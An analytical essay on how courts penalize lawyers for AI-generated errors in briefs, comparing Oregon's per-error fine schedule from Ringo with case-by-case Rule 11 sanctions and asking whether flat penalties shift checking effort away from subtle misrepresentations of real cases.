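# Flat Per-Error Penalties and Discretionary Sanctions as Incentives for Checking AI Output

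## Flat penalties, discretionary sanctions and the errors they punish

People who use AI systems to draft legal briefs, reports or articles are usually still responsible for what they file or publish. A court, government agency or employer may punish them for errors they miss in the draft. Some authorities charge a fixed sum for each error, while others consider the circumstances and decide what punishment the person deserves. Both methods give people a reason to check AI output, but the reasons differ, and they may lead people to look for different errors.

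Courts have dealt with the problem in public since 2023, when two New York lawyers filed a brief they had researched with ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. At least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public tracker of such decisions.

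The lawyer who signs a brief is the checker, the person responsible for verifying AI output before anyone relies on it. *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (Kaste, 2026) reports that long-standing professional rules hold lawyers accountable for the accuracy of their filings, however they produce them. That means reading the cases they cite. If the signer does not check, the opponent may. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the other side's lawyer found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The lawyer who filed it blamed citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases, bringing the total in the appeal papers to 23 fake citations. If the opponent misses the errors, a judge or law clerk has to catch them.

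Each of these later readers spends time that the signer saved. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found that courts agree that opposing counsel, clerks and judges are badly placed to do this work. Showing that a case does not exist can take especially long, because the searcher has to rule out a typing error or a decision missing from the database. Lawyers whom courts catch often plead lack of time, and skipping the check used to have few consequences for them. A penalty moves some of this burden back to the signer, who could have avoided it with the least effort.

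### Three errors and what it takes to find them

A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a case or source that does not exist. In a Nevada federal case, a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real decision. Liu and colleagues also describe a similar error, in which the name of one real case appears with the reference number of another. Checking for either error takes no legal judgment, because the checker only has to type in the citation and see which case, if any, comes up. Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, offers a free tool for this, and the developer version checks against more than 18 million citations.

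A *false quotation* consists of quoted words that do not appear in the source cited. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found one in a motion asking it to order discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The motion attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to a case called *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*. *Deutsch* is real, but it concerned a request for an arrest warrant and does not contain the sentence. The judge could not find the sentence in any other case either. To catch this error, a checker has to open the opinion and search for the words. This requires access to the full text and takes a little more time, but it still gives a yes-or-no answer.

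*Misrepresented authority* is a real source cited for something it does not say. The same Delaware motion relied on a decision called *Terramar* for a point it does not make; the case concerned a motion to dismiss, not discovery. The citation would have passed a lookup and a check in KeyCite, a commercial tool for checking whether a case is still good law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that even a quick skim may reassure the reader, because the case often comes from a related area of law. The only reliable check is to read the decision and judge whether it supports the sentence in the brief. *Terramar* was an easy instance, since anyone who opened it would have seen the mismatch. It is much harder to check a case that discusses the right issue but decides it more narrowly than the brief states, and two competent lawyers may disagree about whether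 the brief has misstated it.

Most misrepresented authority therefore counts as *subtle error*, meaning error that a person can find only by reading and judging the source. Subtle errors also occur outside citations. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points to tests in which strong AI models conceded points their client had no need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Nobody can look up in a database whether a concession was wise. The AI checkers that Liu and colleagues tested also struggled with the subtler categories of error.

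One brief can contain all of these errors. For *Mata*, the case that made fake citations famous, Charlotin lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

### Fixed sums and judged sanctions

A *flat penalty* is a fixed sum for each counted error, whatever the circumstances. Many parking fines work this way, with drivers owing the same amount regardless of why they were late. A *penalty schedule* is a published set of flat penalties, one for each type of error. Oregon brought penalty schedules into AI cases with its fixed penalties for fabricated citations.

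A *discretionary sanction* is a punishment whose kind and size a judge or official chooses after weighing the case. In a patent company's suit against the retailer Overstock, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five of the patent company's lawyers had broken Rule 11(b), the federal rule on what a lawyer certifies by signing a filing, because their papers included fabricated and misrepresented legal authority. The court then used its discretion to release one of the five from further sanctions.

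The sums vary as well. Kaste reported that the lawyers of Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow, were fined $3,000 each, and that in March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. The second figure includes costs, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they give a lawyer little basis for predicting the sanction for filing an unchecked brief.

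In *Mata*, Judge Castel punished the lawyers partly for defending the fake cases after the error came to light instead of withdrawing them. Under a hypothetical flat penalty of $1,000 per fabricated citation, ten citations would have cost them $10,000 whether they defended the cases or confessed the next morning. They would have paid nothing for the seven misrepresented cases unless the court had penalized those too.

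### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call this a choice between rules and standards. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour, before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a judge decides what speed was unreasonable in the circumstances. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for judges assessing what they did.

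Rules are therefore most useful when the conduct is common, because the authority drafts a rule once and saves a little work every time it applies. Suppose that drafting a penalty schedule takes a court system 200 hours more than leaving the matter open, and that each case then takes two hours instead of twelve. The court system recovers the drafting time after 20 cases, not counting the hours lawyers save in working out what the court expects. For conduct that comes up once a decade, the same 200 hours would be wasted. Citation errors from AI tools are frequent and fairly similar, so they are a natural candidate for a rule.

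Kaplow's second argument for rules was that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. A lawyer who knows that each fake case costs $1,000 does not need to study past sanctions decisions.

Kaplow also separated the question of when a law gets its content from the question of how detailed it is, since a rule can be elaborate and a standard only one word long. Flat penalties therefore need not be limited to crude errors. A court could publish a sum for misrepresented authority next to its sum for fabricated citations, but it could not settle in advance whether a particular decision supports a particular sentence. Someone would still have to read and judge case by case, so that part of the schedule would keep most of the running costs of a standard. A body that adopts flat penalties to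 save work thus has a motive to list only the errors it can count without much reading.

A duty to check can extend beyond fabricated citations even where flat penalties cover only a narrow set of errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) records that Florida has amended its court rules so that filings must verify that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". A Texas proposal would require signers to represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. How hard lawyers work at each part of the duty will depend on the consequences of failing at it.

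### Expected penalties

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people weigh what they gain from an offence against what they stand to lose, and that the loss depends on both the size of the punishment and the chance of incurring it. In its simplest form:

**expected penalty = detection probability × size of the penalty**

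*Detection probability* here means the chance that the enforcer (the court or agency that punishes errors) finds an error that the checker let through. The formula assumes that the enforcer punishes every error it finds; if it forgives some, the chance of punishment is lower. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gave the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which is an expected penalty of $100. An enforcer could reach the same expected penalty by catching every offender and fining each $100, or by catching one in a hundred and fining that one $10,000.

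Those three policies have the same effect only on people who are indifferent to risk. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of being caught, and that people who like risk do the opposite. His evidence on serious crimes suggested that the chance of conviction usually mattered more, but lawyers under deadline may not respond the same way. A lawyer who lets a fake case through has usually chosen to save time by checking less, and has rarely decided to deceive anyone.

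Under the formula, a flat penalty gives a lower expected penalty for the kinds of error that courts discover less often. Suppose the penalty is $1,000 for every error and, for illustration, that courts discover half of all fabricated citations but only one in twenty misrepresented authorities. The expected penalty is then $500 for a fabricated citation and $50 for a misrepresented authority. To make them equal, the court would have to charge $10,000 for misrepresentation. If it leaves misrepresentation off the schedule and never punishes it in any other way, the expected penalty for misrepresentation is zero.

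Stigler saw a danger in setting penalties without regard to one another. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he wrote, the thief might as well take $5,000. He also observed that people who write contracts seldom try to enforce promises such as being creative, except where the breach is flagrant and beyond dispute. Reading carefully is a promise of that sort, and citing a nonexistent case is about as flagrant as a breach can be. A court can establish that breach without arguing over what any opinion means.

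### The number of court cases

According to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases of such hallucinations worldwide by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, though Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. New cases have begun to slow, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is not large, all things considered.

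*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) reported 2,203 court matters on one public tracker, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Misrepresentation is thus a large part of what courts already find, even though it is the hardest of the three errors to spot.

With few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, so a misread precedent that nobody notices is not counted. The decline during 2026 may therefore mean that filings contain fewer errors, or that more of the remaining errors are of a kind that goes unnoticed. There is some sign of the second. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a February remark by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes"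 or false statements of law.

A Delaware lawyer's correction to his brief shows that fixing visible errors can leave subtler ones in place. In January 2026, opponents in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. He filed a corrected version the next day. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the new version removed the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly. The judge later ordered him to pay $2,500. The case did not involve a flat per-error penalty, so it is not evidence about how such penalties work, but one could plausibly encourage the same kind of correction.

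Economists would call such a result *displacement*, meaning that effort shifts towards what the enforcer punishes and away from what it does not. This need not happen, because a lawyer who opens a decision to confirm a quotation may go on to read it, and then a penalty for the obvious error also draws some attention to the subtle one. But running every citation through a database leaves less time for reading, and a lawyer who finds no errors that way can feel free to stop checking. Do flat penalties for detectable errors move effort away from subtle ones?

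## Oregon's fixed penalties for fabricated citations

Oregon's penalty schedule comes from an opinion by the chief judge of the state's Court of Appeals, not from a statute or a court rule. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Lagesen (2025) charged a lawyer $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or false statement of law. The higher rate can cover misrepresented authority, so the schedule can penalize errors that a database lookup would miss. In practice, that depends on whether judges take the time to count such errors, and in the two largest cases so far they did not.

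### How the court set the sums

Charles Ringo, who represented himself, appealed in a dispute with a design studio. The studio's lawyer responded with a brief that contained fabricated cases and fabricated law. The court struck the brief, meaning it refused to consider the document, and ordered the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a fine and decide the appeal without a brief from the studio.

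The legal ground for a fine was the lawyer's signature. Under Oregon's rules, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that its legal positions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law, so the certification is false if the law in the brief does not exist. The lawyer apologized but did not clearly explain how the errors got into the brief, and Lagesen wrote that this left little reason to expect better conduct without a sanction. The court weighed the circumstances when deciding whether to punish the lawyer, and began counting errors only after that.

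To set the amounts, Lagesen looked at other appeals courts' sanctions, citing fines of $10,000 in California, $2,500 in Georgia (the most that court's rule allowed) and $1,000 in Illinois, and a compulsory $1,000 donation in Utah. Each was a single sum for the whole episode. She did not explain how she got from these to a penalty per error, or why a false quotation should carry twice the penalty of a nonexistent case.

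The studio's brief had two fabricated citations and one invented statement of law attributed to a real case:

**(2 × $500) + (1 × $1,000) = $2,000**

Lagesen found the $2,000 total within a reasonable range, and it falls between the lowest and highest sums on her list. But the total rises with the number of errors, so ten times as many would have cost $20,000, twice the California fine.

She considered the rates reasonable at least where, as here, the lawyer appeared to be submitting fabricated authority for the first time in circumstances that pointed to AI. She set no rate for a second offence.

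The studio could still file a new brief within 28 days. If it kept the same lawyer, the lawyer had to certify that counsel had not used generative AI to draft the brief, had read every case and other source of law in it, and had verified that every source cited, quoted or paraphrased existed. Counsel could use legal databases and spelling checkers.

Meeting the reading requirement takes more work than avoiding the $500 charge. A lawyer can avoid the charge by looking up each citation in a database, but must open each case to sign the certificate honestly. The lawyer still does not have to certify that each case supports the sentence it is cited for, and the requirement applies only to lawyers the court has already caught.

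### Longer lists of errors

Nine days after *Ringo*, Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke of Oregon's federal court used the same rates in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family's lawsuit over a winery. The plaintiffs' side had filed three briefs with a total of 15 fabricated citations and eight false quotations, according to *Parade of Horribles*, an article on the Washington State bar blog NWSidebar. Clarke fined the lead lawyer $15,500, or $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. He also struck the briefs, dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good and ordered the lawyers to pay the other side's attorney fees.

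The legal news service Mealey's reported fees and costs of $94,704.38, about six times the $15,500 fine, in *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). The local lawyer who had sponsored the case had to pay 15% of the fees and costs, or about $14,200. With the fine, the total was about $110,200. Kaste's figure of $109,700 for an Oregon lawyer probably refers to the same award. A lawyer who had read *Ringo* and budgeted for the per-error charge would have expected about a seventh of the total.

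ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the lead lawyer removed the false material and refiled after the opponents flagged the errors. Clarke called this an attempted cover-up and found that the amended briefing still misstated the law. Those misstatements added nothing to the fine Clarke set under the schedule, since the fabricated citations and quotations account for all $15,500 of it. The lawyer almost certainly refiled before *Ringo*, so the schedule cannot explain why he fixed only the visible errors.

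Clarke's use of the formula did not make fines automatic for fabricated citations in Oregon's federal court. A month earlier, the same court had accepted the remedial steps of a law firm that filed two fabricated citations and promptly admitted it. NWSidebar presents that case as proof that a sanction is not inevitable. Under the *Ringo* rates, the two citations would have cost the firm $1,000.

In March 2026, the state Court of Appeals found at least 15 fabricated citations and at least nine false quotations in a brief filed in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*, an appeal over a revoked licence to grow marijuana. It also found that the brief misstated the holdings of several real cases. *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of the opinion. The opposing lawyer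 had pointed out the fake cases by email in April 2025 and again in a footnote to the answering brief. The lawyer who filed them did nothing for seven months, until the judges asked him about them in person.

Judge Scott Shorr worked out the total under *Ringo*: $7,500 for the citations and $9,000 for the quotations, so at least $16,500. The court then capped the fine at $10,000, and he gave the reasons:

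- The lawyer's written response was due, and filed, before the court decided *Ringo*.
- He explained in detail how the false citations and quotations had got into the brief.
- He acknowledged the need for new office procedures and reported that he had adopted them.

Shorr's reasons for the cap do not include the lawyer's serious health problems, although ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases breaks down how errors occurred* linked them to the lower fine. Shorr mentioned them as part of the lawyer's own account of the period when he filed the brief.

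The first of those reasons will soon stop applying, because every new offender will come before the court after *Ringo*. The other two are ordinary mitigating circumstances, which would not affect a strictly flat penalty. A lawyer caught today could reasonably hope that a full explanation and a new office policy would reduce the penalty, but could not work out by how much.

Spread over the 24 counted errors, $10,000 comes to about $417 each, less than the lowest rate on the schedule. The inaccurate descriptions of real cases added nothing to the fine. Shorr wrote that, given the cap, the court had not spent additional resources on counting them. This was a sensible way to save judges' time, since someone would have had to check the brief against each case and the fine would have stayed at $10,000. The cap also removes the charge for any further fake citation, which matters for how much a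 lawyer checks. But the omission supports the concern about schedules raised in Kaplow's analysis. Oregon's schedule lists misstatements of law at the higher rate, and the court still left them out when counting them would have taken extra work.

The lawyer's new procedures are slight evidence of where effort goes after a sanction. He promised that a lawyer or other qualified staff member would review every citation and authority, that the office would take citations only from Westlaw, Lexis or other verified sources, and that nobody would rush a filing. Taking cases only from a legal database would have kept out all 15 fake ones, but it would have done little to keep the brief from misdescribing real cases. The promised review could catch such errors only if it includes reading the opinions.

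### Attorney fees instead of a count

The next case, *Williams v. Honl* (Lagesen, 2026), contained only the harder kinds of error. The opening brief cited nine cases, and for six of them it gave either a quotation that did not exist or a proposition that nobody could plausibly draw from the case. All six cases were real, so a lookup tool would not have flagged them.

An appendix to the opinion lists the errors case by case. The brief quoted *Staten v. Steel* as saying that private employment disputes are outside the public interest, but the opponent replied that *Staten* did not involve employment. The brief also quoted words from *Tubra v. Cooke* that are not in the decision. It claimed that *Handy v. Lane County* had emphasized transparency in government, but the court found no such emphasis.

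The opponent's answering brief challenged the use of three cases, including *Staten*, but did not address the false quotation from *Tubra* or the misreading of *Handy*. The court identified both in its own order. A paid opponent with every reason to attack the brief had either missed the nonexistent quotation or let it pass. This is only one case, but it suggests that detection of such errors is not certain.

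When the answering brief arrived, the lawyer asked to file an amended version. She said it corrected the legal standard and the citations, and she did not mention AI. The amended brief dropped the *Staten* quotation but still cited the case for a broader distinction between public and private matters. Lagesen called the amended brief "also problematic" and wrote that the proposed fix risked making things worse. The lawyer in *Leiske*, the Delaware fee dispute, had made a similar correction.

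This time the court based the amount on the opponent's attorney fees instead of the number of errors. It ordered the lawyer's side to pay $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of work. Most of those hours had gone into the answering brief, which the opponent would now have to rewrite because the court had struck the brief it answered. About three and a half hours had gone into the request to amend and the order to explain the errors.

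Lagesen noted that this was the first of the court's fabricated-law cases in which a fee award was an option. In the earlier cases, either the opponent had no lawyer and so could not recover fees, or nobody had asked for them. She added no fine because the award compensated the opponent for the harm and was a significant sanction in itself, and because the court was persuaded that the conduct was unlikely to recur. She cited *Ringo* several times, for the court's power to punish and for the required certification, but did not mention or reject the $500 and $1,000 rates.

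Under the schedule, the penalty would have been $6,000 if each of the six cases counted as one error, since false quotations and false statements of law both cost $1,000. *Staten* and *Tubra* each involved both a false quotation and a misreading of the case, and charging for these separately would bring the total to $8,000. In *Ringo*, Lagesen counted one invented proposition attributed to a real case as one error, which favours the lower figure. The lawyer's side paid about $2,000 more in fees than the lower figure and nearly the same as the higher one.

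The opinion's closing passage bears on whether penalties can push lawyers towards the wrong kind of checking. Lagesen wrote that generating a brief with AI and "then simply cite-checking" it "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law." She agreed that cite-checking was important but said it did not require a law degree. In her view, lawyers gain and keep their knowledge by reading new decisions, writing about the law and discussing it with colleagues, and those who let AI replace all that risk losing their claim to be called lawyers. She did not suggest that the penalty schedule encourages mere cite-checking, but she evidently does not think that a lawyer has done the job just by avoiding fake citations.

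Oregon lawyers or their firms must pay both the per-error charge and the fee award in full, because the fund that provides lawyers' compulsory malpractice cover excludes fines, costs and attorney fees that a court imposes on a lawyer as sanctions. OSB Professional Liability Fund's *inBrief* (2026) explains that insuring sanctions would weaken their deterrent effect.

### People who represent themselves

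Courts have not applied the schedule to people who filed fabricated law without a lawyer. In *Powell v. Employment Dept*, Joyce (2026) sanctioned a man seeking unemployment benefits whose briefs contained several fabricated cases, multiple false quotations and many real but irrelevant cases. A trial judge had admonished him about similar errors in separate lawsuits months before his appeal came up for argument, and he had not warned the appeals court. Joyce ordered him to pay $500 in total, based on the earlier warning and the wasted time of the court and the employer, and did not count the errors or mention the *Ringo* rates.

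Three months later, in *Boersma v. Davenport* (Joyce, 2026), the same panel followed *Powell* and fined another self-represented litigant $500 for several fabricated cases and numerous irrelevant ones. This litigant too had known about citation problems from a separate appeal and had not checked this brief for them. For people without lawyers, the court seems to be settling on a fine per person that does not increase with the number of fabricated cases in a brief.

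The Oregon Supreme Court also settled on $500 in *Witkin v. McGreevy* (2026), one of its first two orders on AI fabrications, agreeing with a man who had represented himself and accepted that the amount was appropriate. The court struck his filing but let him resubmit it, with changes only to correct his descriptions of what the cited authorities stood for. He or his lawyer also had to certify that every source existed, but not that anyone had read the sources, as the lawyer in *Ringo* had to.

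The other order, in *Aldridge v. Tussing*, was much harsher. The petitioners admitted that an AI service had produced fake citations and quotations in their papers, and acknowledged the burden on the courts. Buckley (2026) reported in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* that less than 12 hours later they filed another document citing at least four more cases that do not exist. The justices dismissed the whole proceeding, whereas four fake citations would have cost $2,000 at *Ringo* rates.

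The table compares the sums under the schedule with those that judges imposed. Neither *Powell* nor *Boersma* has an exact count, so their figures are minimums. They assume two wherever Joyce used "several" or "multiple" and leave out the irrelevant cases.

| Case | Who filed the errors | Errors counted | Sum under the schedule | Sum imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ringo*, December 2025 | Lawyer | 2 fabricated citations, 1 false statement of law | $2,000 | $2,000 |
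| *Couvrette* (federal), December 2025 | Lawyers | 15 fabricated citations, 8 false quotations | $15,500 | $15,500, plus $94,704.38 in fees and costs |
| *Powell*, February 2026 | Self-represented | No exact count | At least $3,000 | $500 |
| *Doiban*, March 2026 | Lawyer | 15 fabricated citations, 9 false quotations; misstatements not counted | At least $16,500 | $10,000 |
| *Williams*, April 2026 | Lawyer | 6 cases with false quotations or propositions | $6,000 to $8,000 (estimate) | $8,044.25 in fees |
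| *Boersma*, May 2026 | Self-represented | No exact count | At least $1,000 | $500 |
| *Witkin* (Supreme Court), June 2026 | Self-represented | No count in the order | Unknown | $500 |

Judges charged the full scheduled sum only in the first two cases, nine days apart. Since then, they have used the schedule as a starting point in *Doiban* and set the amount in some other way in the other cases. *Ringo* concerned a lawyer, so the $500 sums for self-represented people are not strictly exceptions to that ruling. But even the lawyers' cases are a weak test of a pure flat penalty, because the amount has depended on what the lawyer said afterwards and on whether the opponent asked for fees.

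### The schedule after spring 2026

None of these judges withdrew the rates, but *Doiban* is the latest known decision in which an Oregon court used them to calculate a total. It is therefore uncertain whether the Court of Appeals would still have started from the schedule in late 2026.

In its *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority*, issued after *Williams*, the Oregon Court of Appeals warns the public that it may strike a filing, impose a fine, award attorney fees or dismiss an appeal. The notice summarizes *Ringo* without its per-error rates and does not cite *Doiban*. The only amount in it is the $8,044.25 from *Williams*. Kaplow, in arguing for rules, assumed that people can easily find out what a rule requires, but someone who relies on the notice will not learn that a fake case has cost $500.

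The notice is much clearer about what to check. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare content for a filing must verify that every case exists, that every quotation appears in the case cited, and that every paraphrase is "objectively reasonable in light of what the case actually says." A lawyer cannot meet the last requirement without reading the case. The test is also lenient. A brief that cites a case about reviewability as a ruling on employment disputes would fail, but one that states a holding somewhat too broadly might pass, and many subtle errors are of that kind.

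There is little evidence that courts outside Oregon have copied its formula. *Couvrette* shows that a federal court in the state found the formula convenient. At about the same time, another court fined a self-represented plaintiff $100 for each false citation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). That court's order cited for comparison a Michigan federal sanction from September 2025, more than two months before *Ringo*. Judges may be arriving at per-citation fines independently and setting quite different amounts.

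No one has published figures that could show the penalties' effect on filings. The closest evidence is a public message from Lagesen on 29 April 2026, almost five months after *Ringo*. Jefferson Public Radio's *AI-generated erroneous court filings are 'rapidly escalating,' Oregon appeals judge warns* (2026) reported her as writing that erroneous AI-generated filings were coming from both lawyers and self-represented people and were taking up more and more of the court's resources. In June, the Oregon Supreme Court also described a noticeable increase at both of the state's appellate courts.

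So the schedule did not stop the problem, but it may have slowed it. More people may have been using AI to write briefs, and judges who had been through *Ringo* and *Doiban* were probably looking harder for fake cases. Some of the filings came from people unlikely to have heard of the schedule. The state bar's general counsel told OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, that members of the public were using AI to draft their own pleadings. Charlotin's worldwide count of new cases fell slightly between the first and second quarters of 2026, so Oregon may have been doing worse than average, but neither Oregon court gave a number to compare.

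Lagesen also told judges and staff to record the time they spend on fabricated authority, so that Oregonians could see what it costs if the problem continues. Those records could eventually show whether the burden is growing, but they are less likely to show whether lawyers have started to look up citations instead of reading cases, because nobody records time for a misread case that goes unnoticed.

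## How other courts set sanctions case by case

Most American courts have no fixed penalty for fabricated citations. Federal trial judges usually punish them under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets the judge choose the sanction. Rule 11(c)(4) limits that sanction to "what suffices to deter repetition of the conduct" by the same lawyer or by others in a similar position, so each judge has to estimate how much punishment is enough to deter.

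### What Rule 11 allows

A lawyer's signature carries much the same certification under Rule 11 as under Oregon's rules, and the lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry into the law before signing. A judge who finds a breach can reprimand the lawyer, order training, impose a fine, strike the brief, refer the lawyer for discipline or do nothing. In the worst cases, judges have dismissed the client's claims. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), a law review article on AI errors and Rule 11, explains that a 1983 amendment required judges to sanction every violation they found. Critics called this requirement harsh and said it discouraged lawyers from trying new legal theories. Sanctions have been optional since 1993.

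An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the brief, and a lawyer who does so in time cannot be punished under the rule. A lawyer caught by an opponent may therefore face no penalty, which lowers the expected penalty for filing an unchecked brief. The grace period does not apply when the judge raises the problem, and Rodriguez found that judges generally do so in AI cases.

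Federal appeals courts disagree about how much fault a judge must find before punishing a lawyer on the court's own initiative. Most ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have acted that way. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith. Rodriguez contrasts two cases with three fake citations each. In *United States v. Cohen*, a New York judge found that the lawyer was extremely careless but did not act in bad faith, believing that another lawyer had found the cases. The judge imposed no sanction. In *Nora v. M & A Transport*, a Louisiana judge imposed a fine, training and a disciplinary referral.

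Rule 11 also sets a threshold for sanctions that subtle errors may not meet. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the *Mata* decision, quotes earlier case law under which "merely incorrect legal statements" are not sanctionable. A legal argument is sanctionable only if it is hopeless, with no reasonable case for changing the law. A brief that states a holding somewhat too broadly will rarely meet that test, so a judge who notices the error may be unable to punish it under the rule.

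### How the judge in *Mata* reached $5,000

Castel assessed each lawyer's conduct separately. The one who researched the brief looked for the full text of a decision he was citing, couldn't find it and said nothing. His colleague signed the brief without reading any of the cases in it, and later got more time from the court by falsely claiming to be on vacation.

Several things counted in the lawyers' favour. They were sincerely embarrassed, the press had covered the affair widely, they had clean disciplinary records, and they had not submitted the fake cases for financial gain. Their firm had already arranged training, so ordering more would have been redundant. The airline had not asked for its legal fees. Castel concluded that $5,000 was "sufficient but not more than necessary" to deter them and others, but he did not explain why $2,000 would have been too little. In Becker's account of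 deterrence, the penalty needed depends partly on the chance of getting caught, which Castel did not mention in his reasons for the amount.

The judge's reasoning on bad faith may affect how much lawyers check. He held that signing the brief after no inquiry at all was bad faith, whereas an inadequate inquiry might only have been unreasonable. In the Second Circuit, judges cannot sanction lawyers on their own initiative for conduct that is only unreasonable. A lawyer there gains much protection by doing some checking, but much less by also reading every case closely.

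The misrepresented cases played little part in the decision. Castel noted in a footnote that only one of the real authorities in the brief fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other supported its point in part.

### *Cassata* and the three *Mattox* factors

A New York state judge explained her choice of sanction in more detail in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (Kevins, 2026), a lawsuit over a house that collapsed during building work. The architect's lawyer, an associate who had joined the bar about 14 months earlier, filed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases, attributed a false quotation to one of them, and relied on two real cases for points they do not support. The associate had copied large parts of the brief from another lawyer's brief in an unrelated case, where a judge had already condemned the use of nonexistent cases.

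She said that she had found the earlier brief on Westlaw, the legal database, and had not used AI. Kevins was not convinced but held that the conduct was sanctionable either way. She applied New York's own rule against frivolous conduct and took three factors from *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, a federal case in Oklahoma in which lawyers had filed 28 false or misleading citations:

- **Verification:** whether a person checked every cited authority against a recognized legal source before filing. The associate had not.
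- **Candour:** whether the lawyers promptly admitted and corrected the errors. The associate's letter to the court apologized for "citation inaccuracies" without admitting that two cases did not exist. Her supervisor and another senior lawyer had revised it.
- **Supervision:** whether senior lawyers and the firm had working safeguards. The firm's handbook covered AI but not copying from unchecked briefs, and the supervisor told the court that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff".

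Kevins struck the brief and refused to let the firm file a new one. She fined the associate and her supervisor $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the opponents' legal costs. She considered the apologies and the associate's inexperience but accepted neither as an excuse. She did not refer anyone for discipline.

At Oregon's rates, the same brief would have cost $4,000, or $2,000 if the court had left out the two misrepresented cases. Kevins imposed $10,000, including $9,000 on the supervisor and the firm. Penalizing them gives firms a more direct reason to check what junior lawyers file than charging the signer alone would.

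None of the *Mattox* factors depends on the type of error. In principle this should limit displacement, because a lawyer gets no credit for catching fake cases while leaving the real ones unread. But a busy lawyer could take "verification" to mean only finding each case in a database. Kevins treated the unsupported propositions as separate violations but did not say how much they added to the sanction.

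### Similar errors, different punishments

Kevins attached a chart of 41 earlier cases, listing what the judges had treated as mitigating or aggravating. The table below compares five cases with three nonexistent citations each. Four come from her chart, and the fifth, *Nwaubani*, comes from Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a software vendor's list of 19 American cases. Some of the briefs also had other errors. At Oregon's rates, the fake citations alone would have cost $1,500 in each case.

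| Case | The lawyer's explanation and response | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Cohen*, New York, 2024 | Believed another lawyer had found the cases | None |
| *Hall v. Academy Charter School*, New York, 2025 | Promptly admitted using AI; spouse had died suddenly | Admonishment, no fine |
| *In re Nwaubani*, federal appeals court, 2026 | Denied using AI | Public admonishment, no fine |
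| *Cojom v. Roblen*, Connecticut, 2025 | Promptly admitted the errors, took training, cancelled the AI tool | $500 |
| *Smith v. Farwell*, Massachusetts, 2024 | Admitted the errors, apologized and corrected the papers, but blamed an unknown AI system | $2,000 |

Candour does not explain how severe these sanctions were. The lawyer who denied using AI paid nothing, while two who admitted it paid fines. The sanctions are hard to rank because a public admonishment may cost a lawyer more than $500 in lost clients, but a lawyer reading the list would struggle to tell whether honesty led to a lighter sanction.

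The judge in *Hall* seems to have been lenient out of mercy, but the legal standard mattered too. Kevins's chart records the bereavement, the lawyer's leave and the search for medical help, and Rodriguez adds that the judge compared the facts to *Cohen* and found no bad faith. Two other judges in the same federal district, in *Ramirez v. Humala* and *Benjamin v. Costco*, found bad faith and imposed $1,000 fines even though the lawyers had been open about their errors.

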